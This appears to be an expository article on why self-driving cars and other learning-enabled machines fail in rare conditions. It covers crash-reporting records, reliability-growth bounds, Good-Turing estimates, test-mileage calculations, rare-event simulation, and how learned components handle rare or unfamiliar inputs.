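# Rare conditions and accidents in self-driving cars, robots and other learning-enabled physical systems

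## Learning-enabled machines, rare conditions and the records of their accidents

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car, drone or factory robot, in which software senses and controls physical processes. It is learning-enabled if at least one component learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. Zheng, Mok and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Large-Language Models*, give self-driving cars, delivery drones and surgical robots as examples, and perception and planning as the typical learned parts. Most of the public evidence on how such machines fail comes from road vehicles in the United States, so a car is the best first example.

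A robotaxi carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Its software is an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task within stated limits. A driver assistance system may steer and brake on a motorway, but a human has to supervise it the whole time.

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. A self-driving car's cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the scene many times a second. Perception software turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction software estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering angle and brake pressure.

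Perception is almost always done by a neural network trained on labelled examples, and prediction usually is too. For planning, some companies combine a trained model with hand-written rules that can override it, while others train one large network to go from camera images to a path. Control still relies mostly on conventional feedback engineering. An error early in this chain passes to everything after it, so recording that "the vehicle braked late" does little to explain the cause. If the perception network labels a child as a drifting plastic bag, the car may brake late even though its planner, controller and brakes all worked as designed.

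### Words for unusual conditions

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which engineers designed the system. A robotaxi's domain might be limited to mapped streets in one city, at speeds below 50 miles per hour and when there is no snow.

A rare state is a condition of the machine or its surroundings that is present for a small share of operating time. Examples include traffic lights that are dark because of a power cut and mud on a camera lens. Rare states can fall within the operational design domain, since a company that offers rides in a city usually still offers them during a power cut.

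An edge case is a rare or unusual situation that needs its own handling, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Some authors use the term for anything under-represented in the training data. Strictly speaking, a corner case combines two or more unusual or extreme values, such as a low sun straight ahead and a wet road that reflects it. The network might handle either condition alone but not both together. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms.

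An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data engineers used to train a component, though it may be common on the road. A snowy street is ordinary in Minneapolis in January, but it is out-of-distribution for a network whose training images all came from Phoenix. Conversely, a rare event can be in-distribution if engineers stage or simulate it thousands of times and include the results in the training data.

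### The claim and its rivals

In *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021) make a version of the claim that learning-enabled machines have accidents mainly in rare conditions. They write that many reported collisions of self-driving cars relate to rare or previously unseen corner cases, and they give two examples. A Tesla hit a trailer that was white against a bright sky and rode high off the ground, and a Google self-driving car ran into a bus after a wrong decision in what they class as rare conditions. Two collisions can show that accidents happen in rare conditions, but not that most do, and the paper gives no count.

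Their formal definition also differs from the everyday one. An input *x* is a corner case if, after some perturbation no larger than a small fixed bound ε, the network's output differs from the true label of *x*. The definition doesn't consider how often an input occurs, so a common image can satisfy it, which is one source of the dispute over what counts as rare.

Three positions compete in what follows:

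- The rare-state view holds that developers find and repair the common failures first, so that the remaining accidents come mostly from a long list of unusual conditions.
- On the ordinary-traffic view, the machines still fail at everyday tasks such as judging what the car ahead will do, and rare conditions get more attention than their part in the accidents deserves.
- Holders of the system view accept that a rare condition often starts an accident, but place the cause in the weak safeguards that let it run to the end.

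Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety engineer, briefly stated the first position in his 2018 post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*. He warned that a heavy tail of surprises (so many kinds of rare event that together they make up much of the probability) could defeat a development process of driving until something fails and then fixing it.

### Who writes the accident records

Companies write most of the public record about their own vehicles. The largest American collection of these records comes from the Standing General Order, in which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

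A crash is reportable if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed over control, or the driver grabbed the wheel, just before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. The company must report the crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For an ADS, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needed towing.

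Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly if property damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. A minor rear-end collision between a robotaxi and another car is therefore reported only if the robotaxi hit the other car. Driver-assistance crashes have no monthly category, so the ADS and driver-assistance counts do not measure the same thing.

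NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. An outsider would need the last two to judge whether a crash took place in a rare condition. Road surface, roadway type and the object struck remain public, but an entry of "wet" for road surface does not show whether the water contributed to the crash.

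NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the data, adds further cautions. Companies must report allegations even if they have not verified them or do not accept them. The same crash can appear more than once. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, so manufacturers never hear about some crashes. Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive.

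California keeps its own records through its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing and for commercial deployment. Under the testing rules that applied until 2026, a manufacturer had ten days to report any collision that caused damage, injury or death. The form covers weather, lighting and road surface, and includes a short account by the company. The DMV publishes it after removing personal details. Reporting has no dollar threshold for damage, so the records include minor scrapes that the federal data now leave out.

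Test fleets also filed yearly disengagement reports, which listed each time the automated mode switched off and the miles driven in it. People used these figures to rank companies, but the figures could not support such rankings. The California DMV explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old duty covered any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which led companies to over-report events with no bearing on safety. A company that told its test drivers to intervene early looked worse than one that told them to wait. The DMV also did not require the reports for operation under a deployment permit, so there were none for the commercial driverless service, the part that most interests the public.

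California approved replacement rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking as well as collisions, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking* in the trucking magazine CCJ. What each company must report depends on its type of permit. A system failure during a test counts only if the malfunction made the test driver take over. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that the rules also expand the data on miles travelled and that some provisions take effect in stages. The new failure counts and the old disengagement counts measure different things, so they don't form a single trend.

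Recall filings come from manufacturers too. Federal law requires a company to recall vehicles or equipment with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The company must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that such a defect exists, a decision that often follows an NHTSA investigation. The filing gives the number of vehicles, a description of the defect, a chronology and the remedy, which for an ADS is often a software update that the fleet has already received. The filing is public, but the company may ask NHTSA to keep supporting documents confidential. A recall shows that a failure was serious enough to repair across a fleet, but not how often the condition behind it arises. A company may never file a recall for a fault that it judges harmless or repairs in a routine update.

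The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, writes the most detailed accounts. Its staff collect vehicle data, interview witnesses and examine both the machine and the company's practices. The Board then publishes a probable cause and recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. The companies involved usually take part in the fact-finding, and the Board can withhold trade secrets. It chooses which road crashes to investigate, generally those that involve a death or raise a new safety question. Because of this selection, its reports are nearly useless for estimating how common a kind of accident is, though they are good evidence of how a particular accident unfolded.

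### Count, share and rate

Arguments about rare conditions often go wrong because people quote different quantities. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles, 200,000 of them in heavy rain, and has 40 crashes, 8 of them in heavy rain.

| Quantity | Heavy rain | All other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 200,000 (2%) | 9,800,000 (98%) |
| Number of crashes (count) | 8 | 32 |
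| Share of all crashes | 20% | 80% |
| Crashes per million miles (rate) | 40 | about 3.3 |

Heavy rain is about twelve times as dangerous per mile, and four crashes in five happen without it. Both statements are true. The quantities connect through exposure, meaning how much the fleet operates in each condition:

share of crashes = share of miles × (rate in the condition ÷ overall rate)

In this example, heavy rain's share of accidents is 2% × (40 ÷ 4) = 20%. Learned components can do worse in rare conditions, as measured by accident rate, even if those conditions don't account for most accidents. For heavy rain to account for most accidents at 2% of the miles, its accident rate would have to exceed 25 times the overall rate. Many rare conditions could together account for half of all accidents without any one of them coming near that figure.

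Crash counts can also fall without the cars driving any better. If an operator parks its fleet whenever heavy rain is forecast, crashes in heavy rain fall to zero.

A small number of crashes leaves the rate uncertain even when the miles are known. If crashes occur independently, 8 crashes in 200,000 miles are consistent with a true rate between about 17 and 79 per million miles (a 95% confidence interval). With no crashes over the same distance, a true rate as high as 15 per million miles would remain plausible, more than four times the fleet's rate in other weather. The federal crash reports supply counts and, with the gaps described above, rough shares, but not mileage. Calculating the crash rate in heavy rain requires another source for the miles driven in heavy rain, and a company's total mileage is not a substitute.

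### How far the reports explain causes

Even a complete list of crashes would not explain why each one happened. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2019), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, describe a study of 377 reports from open incident databases in aviation, road transport, rail, energy and other sectors. They judged the root-cause analyses to be poor. Some did not go deep enough, some would have been too costly or technically infeasible to take further, and the researchers could not access others. The reports rarely documented root causes, such as software faults or wrong specifications, in a way that revealed much about the technology or its development.

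Analyses were deeper in aerospace, rail and power plants than in the car industry, a difference that Gleirscher and colleagues attributed to regulation. Open databases tended to be less informative than closed ones. In car reports, relatively few incidents were attributed to technology, perhaps because the technology was sound or because nobody had looked hard enough to find the fault. One of the eight safety experts the researchers interviewed thought the true number of software-related incidents was probably much larger than the known number. The researchers suspected the same but said they lacked clear evidence.

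The sample dates from 2018 or earlier and was not specific to learning-enabled machines, so it supports general caution about incident reports but not an estimate of how often ADS crashes are wrongly explained. As an example, the same paper describes a fatal accident involving unintended acceleration in a Toyota. A first analysis blamed floor mats and sticky throttle pedals. NASA experts then tested the control system and ran automated analysis on it, but the results were inconclusive. A third team reviewed the code and found defects in the software and the safety architecture that were the likely causes.

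Newer work on AI incidents in general finds a similar shortage. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases hold mostly high-level information, which is enough to sort incidents into broad classes, while developers can collect much fuller data on their own systems. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still calls incident analysis in AI safety nascent. Self-driving cars have one advantage over most AI products because, according to NHTSA, an ADS tends to have advanced data recording and companies can generally report its crashes in great detail. The companies hold those recordings, and the public sees the companies' written narratives, except for anything NHTSA agrees to keep confidential.

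## The rare-state view: testing and repair leave rare failures behind

The statistical case for the rare-state view applies to any machine that engineers improve by running it and repairing what goes wrong, with or without a neural network. Testing soon reveals a fault that causes a failure every thousand miles, but it will probably never reveal one that causes a failure every ten billion miles. Engineers therefore fix the common failures first, and the remaining failures come from increasingly rare conditions. How much safer the machine becomes depends on how many rare faults it had to begin with.

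### One surprise per million miles

*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, gives the example of a self-driving car that meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles on average. Its developer drives a billion test miles and repairs the cause of every surprise that comes up. The benefit of these repairs depends on how many kinds of surprise make up that average.

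With 100 kinds, each comes up once per 100 million miles, or about ten times in a billion-mile test. The chance that a particular kind never appears is e^(−10), roughly 1 in 22,000, so the developer almost certainly finds and repairs all 100.

With 100,000 kinds of surprise, each kind comes up once per 100 billion miles. The billion test miles produce about 1,000 surprises, but nearly every one is a new kind, and repairing them removes only 1% of the kinds. The car then averages 1.01 million miles between surprises. Halving the rate would take about 69 billion test miles.

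Koopman calls this obstacle the heavy-tail testing ceiling. He had no measurement showing which of the two cases real roads resemble, and his slide describing the real world as a heavy-tail distribution has a question mark after the phrase. He was more definite eight years later in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), where he writes that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and learned that there are too many edge cases to catch them all. He thinks catching enough of them to make the remaining risk tolerable is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

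He expects so many kinds partly because ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go, but if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. People, poles and stop signs are all common in training data, but a car that recognises each of them can still do the wrong thing here.

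As a rough calculation, suppose a street scene has 30 possible unusual features, each present 1% of the time and independent of the rest. Any particular three coincide in about one moment in a million. But there are 4,060 ways to choose three features from 30, and at least three are present at once in about one moment in 300. A test fleet would therefore meet such combinations constantly but would very seldom meet any particular one.

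Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving technology, makes a similar case in its post *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026). It argues that most driving data shows ordinary driving, so collecting more of it helps less and less with rare cases. Mobileye says it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, so it has plenty of data. The post also promotes two products but gives no figures for how much they reduce failures.

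One of those products, Meteor, searches recorded driving for failures that recur in related scenes, such as those with partly hidden pedestrians. Mobileye deliberately excludes "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that training against them is unrealistic. This strategy points to a weakness in Koopman's example, which assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds fall into families of 100, and one repair fixes a whole family, each family comes up once per billion miles. A billion-mile test then finds about 63% of the families, and once those are repaired, the car averages 2.7 million miles between surprises. With families of 1,000, the example becomes the same as the easy case with 100 kinds. How much testing and repair can achieve therefore depends on how far each repair carries over to related situations, as well as on how varied the roads are.

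### How repair changes the mix of failures

Real systems start with both common and rare faults. A hypothetical car has 10 common faults that each cause a failure once per 100,000 miles, and 10,000 rare ones that each cause a failure once per 10 billion miles. Engineers drive it for a million miles and repair each fault the first time it causes a failure.

| Stage | Common faults: failures per million miles | Rare faults: failures per million miles | Share of failures from common faults |
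|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| After a million miles of perfect test-and-fix | 0.005 | 1 | 0.5% |
| The same, but one common fault resists repair | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The middle row illustrates the rare-state view. After a million miles, a common fault has only an e^(−10) chance of having gone unnoticed, while the engineers will probably have met just one of the 10,000 rare faults. More than 99% of the remaining failures come from rare faults, but those faults cause no more failures than they did at the start, and the car fails about a hundred times less often. Nearly all its failures now happen in strange conditions because repair has succeeded, although that could sound like bad news on its own.

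In the bottom row, a single common fault that the engineers cannot repair is enough to keep everyday failures in the large majority. Slow repair has a similar effect for a while. If each failure has only a one-in-five chance of leading to a successful repair, common faults still cause 93% of failures after a million miles, and their share drops to about 20% only after three million. The argument that failures cluster in rare states therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that developers really do eliminate common failures, and some repairs to robotaxis have failed.

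In 1984, Edward Adams of IBM published the classic field data on how unevenly faults cause failures. He studied large software products in use by customers and treated each fault as having its own failure rate. About a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running on one machine. Most of the benefit of preventive repair would come from fixing a relatively small number of faults that caused failures often, and users found those early in a product's life. Adams concluded that after some hundreds of months of use, the typical user would do better to install fixes for most newly found faults only after those faults caused trouble, partly because fixes introduce faults of their own.

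These data support the first half of the argument well, since failure rates differ by orders of magnitude and the worst faults appear early. They give less support to a heavy tail. The slow faults in Adams's products were numerous but together caused few failures, whereas Koopman's ceiling requires rare faults so numerous that their combined effect matters. Adams's data came from mainframe programs, which don't face the situations a car meets on the road, such as construction workers. Rare faults also matter more in a large fleet. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years on one machine appears about twice a year across 10,000 machines, and a robotaxi company usually runs much the same software in all its cars.

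### A bound on the failures that remain

The two examples above depend on invented failure rates. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Bishop and Bloomfield found a limit that holds for any failure rates, provided engineers repair each fault the first time it causes a failure. They measured use in hours, but the limit works equally well with miles.

Take a fault that causes λ failures per mile. The chance that it causes none in T miles, and so remains in the system, is e^(−λT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T miles is therefore

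λ × e^(−λT)

This is small if λ is large, because engineers have almost certainly repaired the fault, and small if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The maximum lies in between. The derivative with respect to λ is e^(−λT) × (1 − λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T. Putting that value back in gives a contribution of 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this on average, and expected contributions add up, so for N faults:

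expected failure rate after T miles ≤ N/(eT)

After T miles of testing, the most troublesome faults that can be expected to remain are those that cause a failure about once in T miles. After a million miles, for example, they are faults that cause a failure about once in a million miles. This holds whether the system started with mostly common or mostly rare faults.

The bound is useful only when N, the number of faults, is small enough. For Koopman's 100 kinds of surprise, it guarantees that a billion miles of test-and-fix will leave, on average, no more than one surprise per 27 million miles. For his 100,000 kinds, it permits up to 37 per million miles, which is useless because the car started with only one per million. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the limiting case of infinitely many, infinitely small faults, in which testing and correction leave the failure rate unchanged. Engineers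 can estimate N for conventional software from the number of lines of code, but there is no obvious equivalent for a trained network.

Bishop and Bloomfield first assumed that removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, that the pattern of use stays stable, and that engineers detect and correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. They then relaxed these assumptions. A bad repair that replaces one fault with another has little effect on the bound in the long run. Poor diagnosis has a larger effect, because if engineers need *d* failures to find each fault, the bound becomes Nd/(eT).

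Reliability can fall temporarily when a system is used in new conditions. Bishop and Bloomfield plotted field data from a type of telephone switch and found that reliability sometimes fell after years of use, apparently when switches were installed at new sites whose settings or usage patterns triggered new faults. A robotaxi company that opens in a new city faces a similar risk. Even if its cars have driven 100 million miles elsewhere, those miles could not have revealed a fault that only the new city's streets can trigger.

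Most of the data they examined fitted the bound fairly well over long periods, but they cautioned that much of it came from mass-produced industrial systems, where their assumptions are most likely to hold. The bound can also be far too pessimistic, because it is exact only if every fault has the same failure rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic version for rates that follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. They argue that the branching structure of programs naturally produces distributions close to this shape.

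### Estimating the chance of something new

Nobody knows N for a self-driving car, but a log of past failures contains some information about the kinds that are still missing from it. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the key idea while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events

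Suppose a developer has logged 200 surprises, and 60 kinds appear in the log only once. The next surprise then has about a 30% chance of being of a new kind. If surprises occur once per 100,000 miles, new kinds turn up about once per 330,000 miles.

The estimate works because two quantities are nearly equal. If a kind makes up a fraction *p* of all events, the chance that it is absent from *n* events and then comes next is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once among *n* events is np(1 − p)^(n−1), and dividing by *n* gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which differs from the first expression only by a factor of 1 − p. Adding over all kinds shows that the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by *n*, slightly overestimates, on average, the chance that the next event is of a new kind.

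A developer can use this to tell Koopman's two cases apart. If the developer logs 200 surprises without changing the software, and there are 100 equally common kinds of surprise, about 27 would be one-offs and the estimate would be about 14%. With 100,000 equally common kinds, nearly all 200 would be one-offs and the estimate would be close to 100%. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the expected squared error of the Good-Turing estimate from n events is at most about 0.61/n, so with 200 events the typical error is below six percentage points.

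Software testers already use the method. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares testing to a survey of species in a rainforest, where each test input is an animal and each kind of behaviour is a species. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably many more that nobody has seen. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program automatically generated inputs, on six open-source programs for a combined 8.2 months. He found the estimates reasonably accurate, even though this fuzzer chooses new inputs partly based on earlier ones.

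However, a fuzzer's inputs do not resemble what users do. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the same fraction to user reports, so that a defect counts in proportion to how many people run into it. The log must record every encounter, because a list with one entry per defect would make every defect appear to have been seen only once. They call the fraction a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was at or above the true value in 53% of runs. In the other 47%, a company using it to decide whether to release a product would have underestimated the risk.

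Applying the estimate to driving raises further difficulties. The estimate depends on how finely conditions are divided into kinds. If a dark traffic light at a crossroads and one at a T-junction count as different kinds, the log will contain more one-offs and the estimate will rise. The logged miles also have to resemble the miles to come, which they won't if the company is about to expand into snowy areas. And a learned component may handle a condition badly even after seeing it three times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) addresses this last problem by extending the Good-Turing approach to estimate the total probability of conditions with fewer examples than a chosen minimum.

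### How many miles a demonstration would take

Test driving has a second job besides finding faults, which is to show that the finished vehicle is safe. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to do this. The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. If the chance of getting through one mile without a failure is R, the distance needed for a confidence level C is

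n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

When failures are rare, the number of failure-free miles needed to demonstrate a given failure rate with 95% confidence is about three divided by that rate. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher, and stronger claims would require much more driving.

| Aim of the test driving | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
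|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

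The required distance falls from 11 billion miles to 5 billion if the test doesn't need an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but a fleet that really is 20% safer would then have only an even chance of showing it.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Such a fleet would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. These durations are now more outdated than the distances. A hypothetical fleet of 5,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive 275 million miles in 13 months. Testing in rare conditions would still take far more driving. If heavy rain makes up 2% of a fleet's driving, the fleet must drive almost 14 billion miles to collect 275 million in heavy rain, and heavy rain is common compared with most of what Koopman has in mind.

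*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares the RAND figures with similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo and objects that all of them rest on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. RAND's figure of 275 million miles comes from the binomial distribution, so the objection does not apply to it. The objection is also weak against the figure of 5 billion miles, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance and Kalra and Paddock treat the Gaussian approximation as adequate above 30.

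A deeper problem with combining this calculation with test-and-fix is that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. Every repair breaks that assumption, so miles driven before a repair are weaker evidence about the car after it. A developer can avoid this by freezing the software, but then can't improve it. According to another message in the thread, the assumption is normally wrong, but the calculation is still useful as a check because a safety claim that fails even under these ideal conditions is an overclaim.

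### Searching for rare failures in simulation

Because waiting for rare events takes so long, engineers also try to produce them on purpose, and the standard technique is importance sampling. Suppose one ordinary traffic situation in a million leads to a crash. A plain simulation would need about 100 million runs to produce 100 crashes. If engineers know roughly which situations are dangerous, they can choose situations so that one run in ten ends in a crash, and get 100 crashes from about 1,000 runs. They then weight each result by how often that situation occurs on the road, divided by how often they picked it. Here each crash gets a weight of 1/100,000, so 100 crashes in 1,000 runs give an estimated crash rate of one in a million.

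*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* (2026), by DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes how to find dangerous situations. After each simulation, a statistical model updates its estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the next test is chosen close to it. Engineers then draw some of their tests from the suspected danger zone and the rest from normal operation, in case the model's estimate is wrong. In simulated trials of a car following another and a drone holding its height, DNV reports more stable estimates and tighter upper limits on the failure probability than with ordinary random testing.

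Shuo Feng and colleagues achieved much larger gains in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Starting from recordings of real traffic, they trained simulated drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that would best test a self-driving car. Such moments are so rare that an ordinary learning algorithm would train almost entirely on uneventful driving, so the researchers cut the uneventful stretches from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than in normal traffic, and the weighting kept the estimated crash rate unbiased. A speed-up of that size would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

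The speed-up applies only to crashes that the simulation can produce. Feng and colleagues varied what surrounding vehicles do, so their method can discover that a car handles a sudden cut-in badly at a particular speed and distance. It would miss a car's tendency to mistake smoke for a solid wall unless somebody had put smoke into the simulator. Weighting does not help, because it corrects only how often the modelled situations occur. DNV therefore makes its guarantee conditional on a sufficiently realistic simulator and the right assumptions about normal operation.

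Koopman made the same objection to simulation and closed test tracks in 2018, writing that each "only tests things you have thought of". Repeating the same tests after every repair makes this problem worse, because the developer gradually removes the faults those tests can find and learns nothing about the others. In the abstract of his *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he suggests using road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situations, which would add dimensions to the search. He also argues that vehicles need some way to detect surprises so that they can stay safe in situations nobody imagined.

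## The rare-state view: why learned components do worse on what they seldom saw

Testing a machine and fixing the faults found leaves rare faults behind, even if the machine has no learned parts. Learned components have a further problem because they get their behaviour from examples, and their training data contains few examples of rare conditions. A programmer can write a rule for dark traffic lights without ever having seen one, but a network needs examples of them, or of something similar enough to generalise from.

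### One sample in a million

Engineers train a neural network by feeding it a batch of samples and calculating which way a small change to each of its adjustable numbers (parameters) would reduce the error. These directions make up the gradient. Calculating the gradient from all the data at every step would take too long, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch. If the estimates vary too much between batches, training makes little progress.

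Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), argue that rare dangers make this estimate extremely noisy. They define the rarity *r* of a set of events as

r = −log₁₀(probability that a sample belongs to the set)

An event present in one sample in a million therefore has a rarity of 6, which is not especially rare on the road. If each sample is a moment of driving, a two-second danger that occurs once in about 560 hours has this rarity. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is once in 17,000 miles. With batches of 1,000 samples, 999 batches in 1,000 would not include it.

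Their theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient from the same samples. One averages the contributions of all samples, and the other counts every ordinary sample as zero and keeps only the rare ones. Let Y be a single sample's contribution to one component of the gradient, and μ the true value of that component. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Zero average: the contributions of ordinary samples cancel out, so dropping them leaves the average at μ.
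- Equal size: Y² is as large on average for rare samples as for all samples.

For a single sample, the variance is E[Y²] − μ² if everything counts. If only rare samples count, the equal-size assumption makes it 10^(−r) × E[Y²] − μ², which is at most 10^(−r) times as large. Hence

variance using all samples ≥ 10^r × variance using only rare samples

For an event seen once in a million samples, the factor is at least a million. Variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so an estimate from all the data would need batches at least a million times larger to be equally steady. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but *r* is a logarithm, so the factor only doubles when the event becomes half as common.

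The factor of a million depends on ordinary samples being very noisy, with contributions that are each as large as a rare sample's but average out to zero. If these contributions were typically 100 times smaller than those of rare samples, the factor would be about 100. If they were 1,000 times smaller, it would be about 2, and if they were all zero, dropping them would change nothing.

The two assumptions also tend to hold at different times. Liu and Feng defend the equal-size assumption mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. But a driving network then still has a lot to learn from ordinary samples, such as how to stay in a lane, so their contributions don't average to zero. Later the network has less to learn from ordinary driving, but its errors there are usually smaller too, so the equal-size assumption is less likely to hold.

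Liu and Feng say that neither assumption is strictly necessary in practice. Their own earlier work fits the theorem best. When Feng and colleagues trained simulated drivers to endanger a self-driving car, they cut out the uneventful stretches, which contained nothing useful for learning an attack. For a car learning to drive, the factor of a million is idealised, and nobody has measured it.

Liu and Feng also claim that rarity is the real difficulty, whether or not the distribution of dangerous events has a long tail. This is true of their theorem, which uses only the total probability of all dangerous events, so the result is the same for 100 kinds of danger as for 100,000. But the number of kinds determines how much test-and-fix can achieve. It also affects learning, because a network learns more about a danger from a thousand examples of it than from one example each of a thousand unrelated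 dangers.

### Imbalanced classes

Rarity also biases a network's choice between labels. Suppose the training images contain a million upright lorries for every overturned one. A network that minimises its average error ends up approximating Bayes' rule:

odds of "overturned" = strength of the evidence in the image × odds in the training data

The evidence in the image has to favour "overturned" by more than a million to one before that becomes the more likely label. Choosing the more likely label produces the fewest mistakes on the training data, but it is a bad policy on the road, where a false alarm causes a needless stop and a missed lorry could kill someone.

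Engineers usually respond by training the network on the rare class more often or by giving errors on it more weight. According to Liu and Feng, these methods usually work only when common examples outnumber rare ones by less than 1,000 to one, while the ratio in safety-critical perception often exceeds a million to one. They take the second figure from Kalra and Paddock's RAND work, which counts crashes, injuries and deaths per mile rather than objects in training images, so the two ratios are only loosely comparable.

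Repeating rare examples balances the classes, but if there are only ten images of overturned lorries, the network may simply memorise them. Researchers therefore try to find or manufacture new examples. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of high-risk driving scenarios, 87 of which identified or generated such cases. The limitations it lists include unrealistic scenarios and the gap between simulated and real data.

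### Familiar objects in new combinations

Balancing the classes doesn't help when every object in a scene is common and only their combination is rare. In Koopman's stop-sign example, a car should respond differently to a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed sign than to a worker holding a portable one. Suppose a training set has 10,000 scenes of a person touching the pole of a stop sign, and the sign is fixed in 9,990 of them. A network that treats every sign as fixed is right in 99.9% of these scenes, and only the other ten produce errors it can learn from.

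Koopman lists cues that could separate the two cases, such as high-visibility clothing, nearby roadworks, the position of the pole's base and a detailed map. None is fully reliable because, for example, the roadworks may be round a corner or the map may be wrong. School crossings are harder still, because a stop paddle applies only when someone holds it out towards traffic, not when it hangs at their side. A student may also be wearing a T-shirt with a stop sign printed on it.

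His own team found a related failure in an early perception system, which had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. He gives no figures, but the case shows how a condition that is common in the world can be rare in the data. Training data can also have gaps between familiar conditions. A network trained on dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as either, more or less arbitrarily.

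### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar scenes would be less dangerous if the network's output reliably showed that they were unfamiliar. A standard classifier turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 100% across the labels it was built with, and usually has no label for "none of these". With two labels, the probability of the first is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

where *d* is the difference between the two scores. A difference of 5 gives 99.3%, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995%.

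Many networks are built from units whose output is made up of straight-line pieces. If an input moves steadily away from the training data in one direction, *d* eventually follows a straight line too. Unless that line is flat, the network's confidence in one of the labels approaches 100%. Camera images can't move away indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. So the mathematics explains why confidence need not fall as a scene becomes stranger, but not how often this happens on the road.

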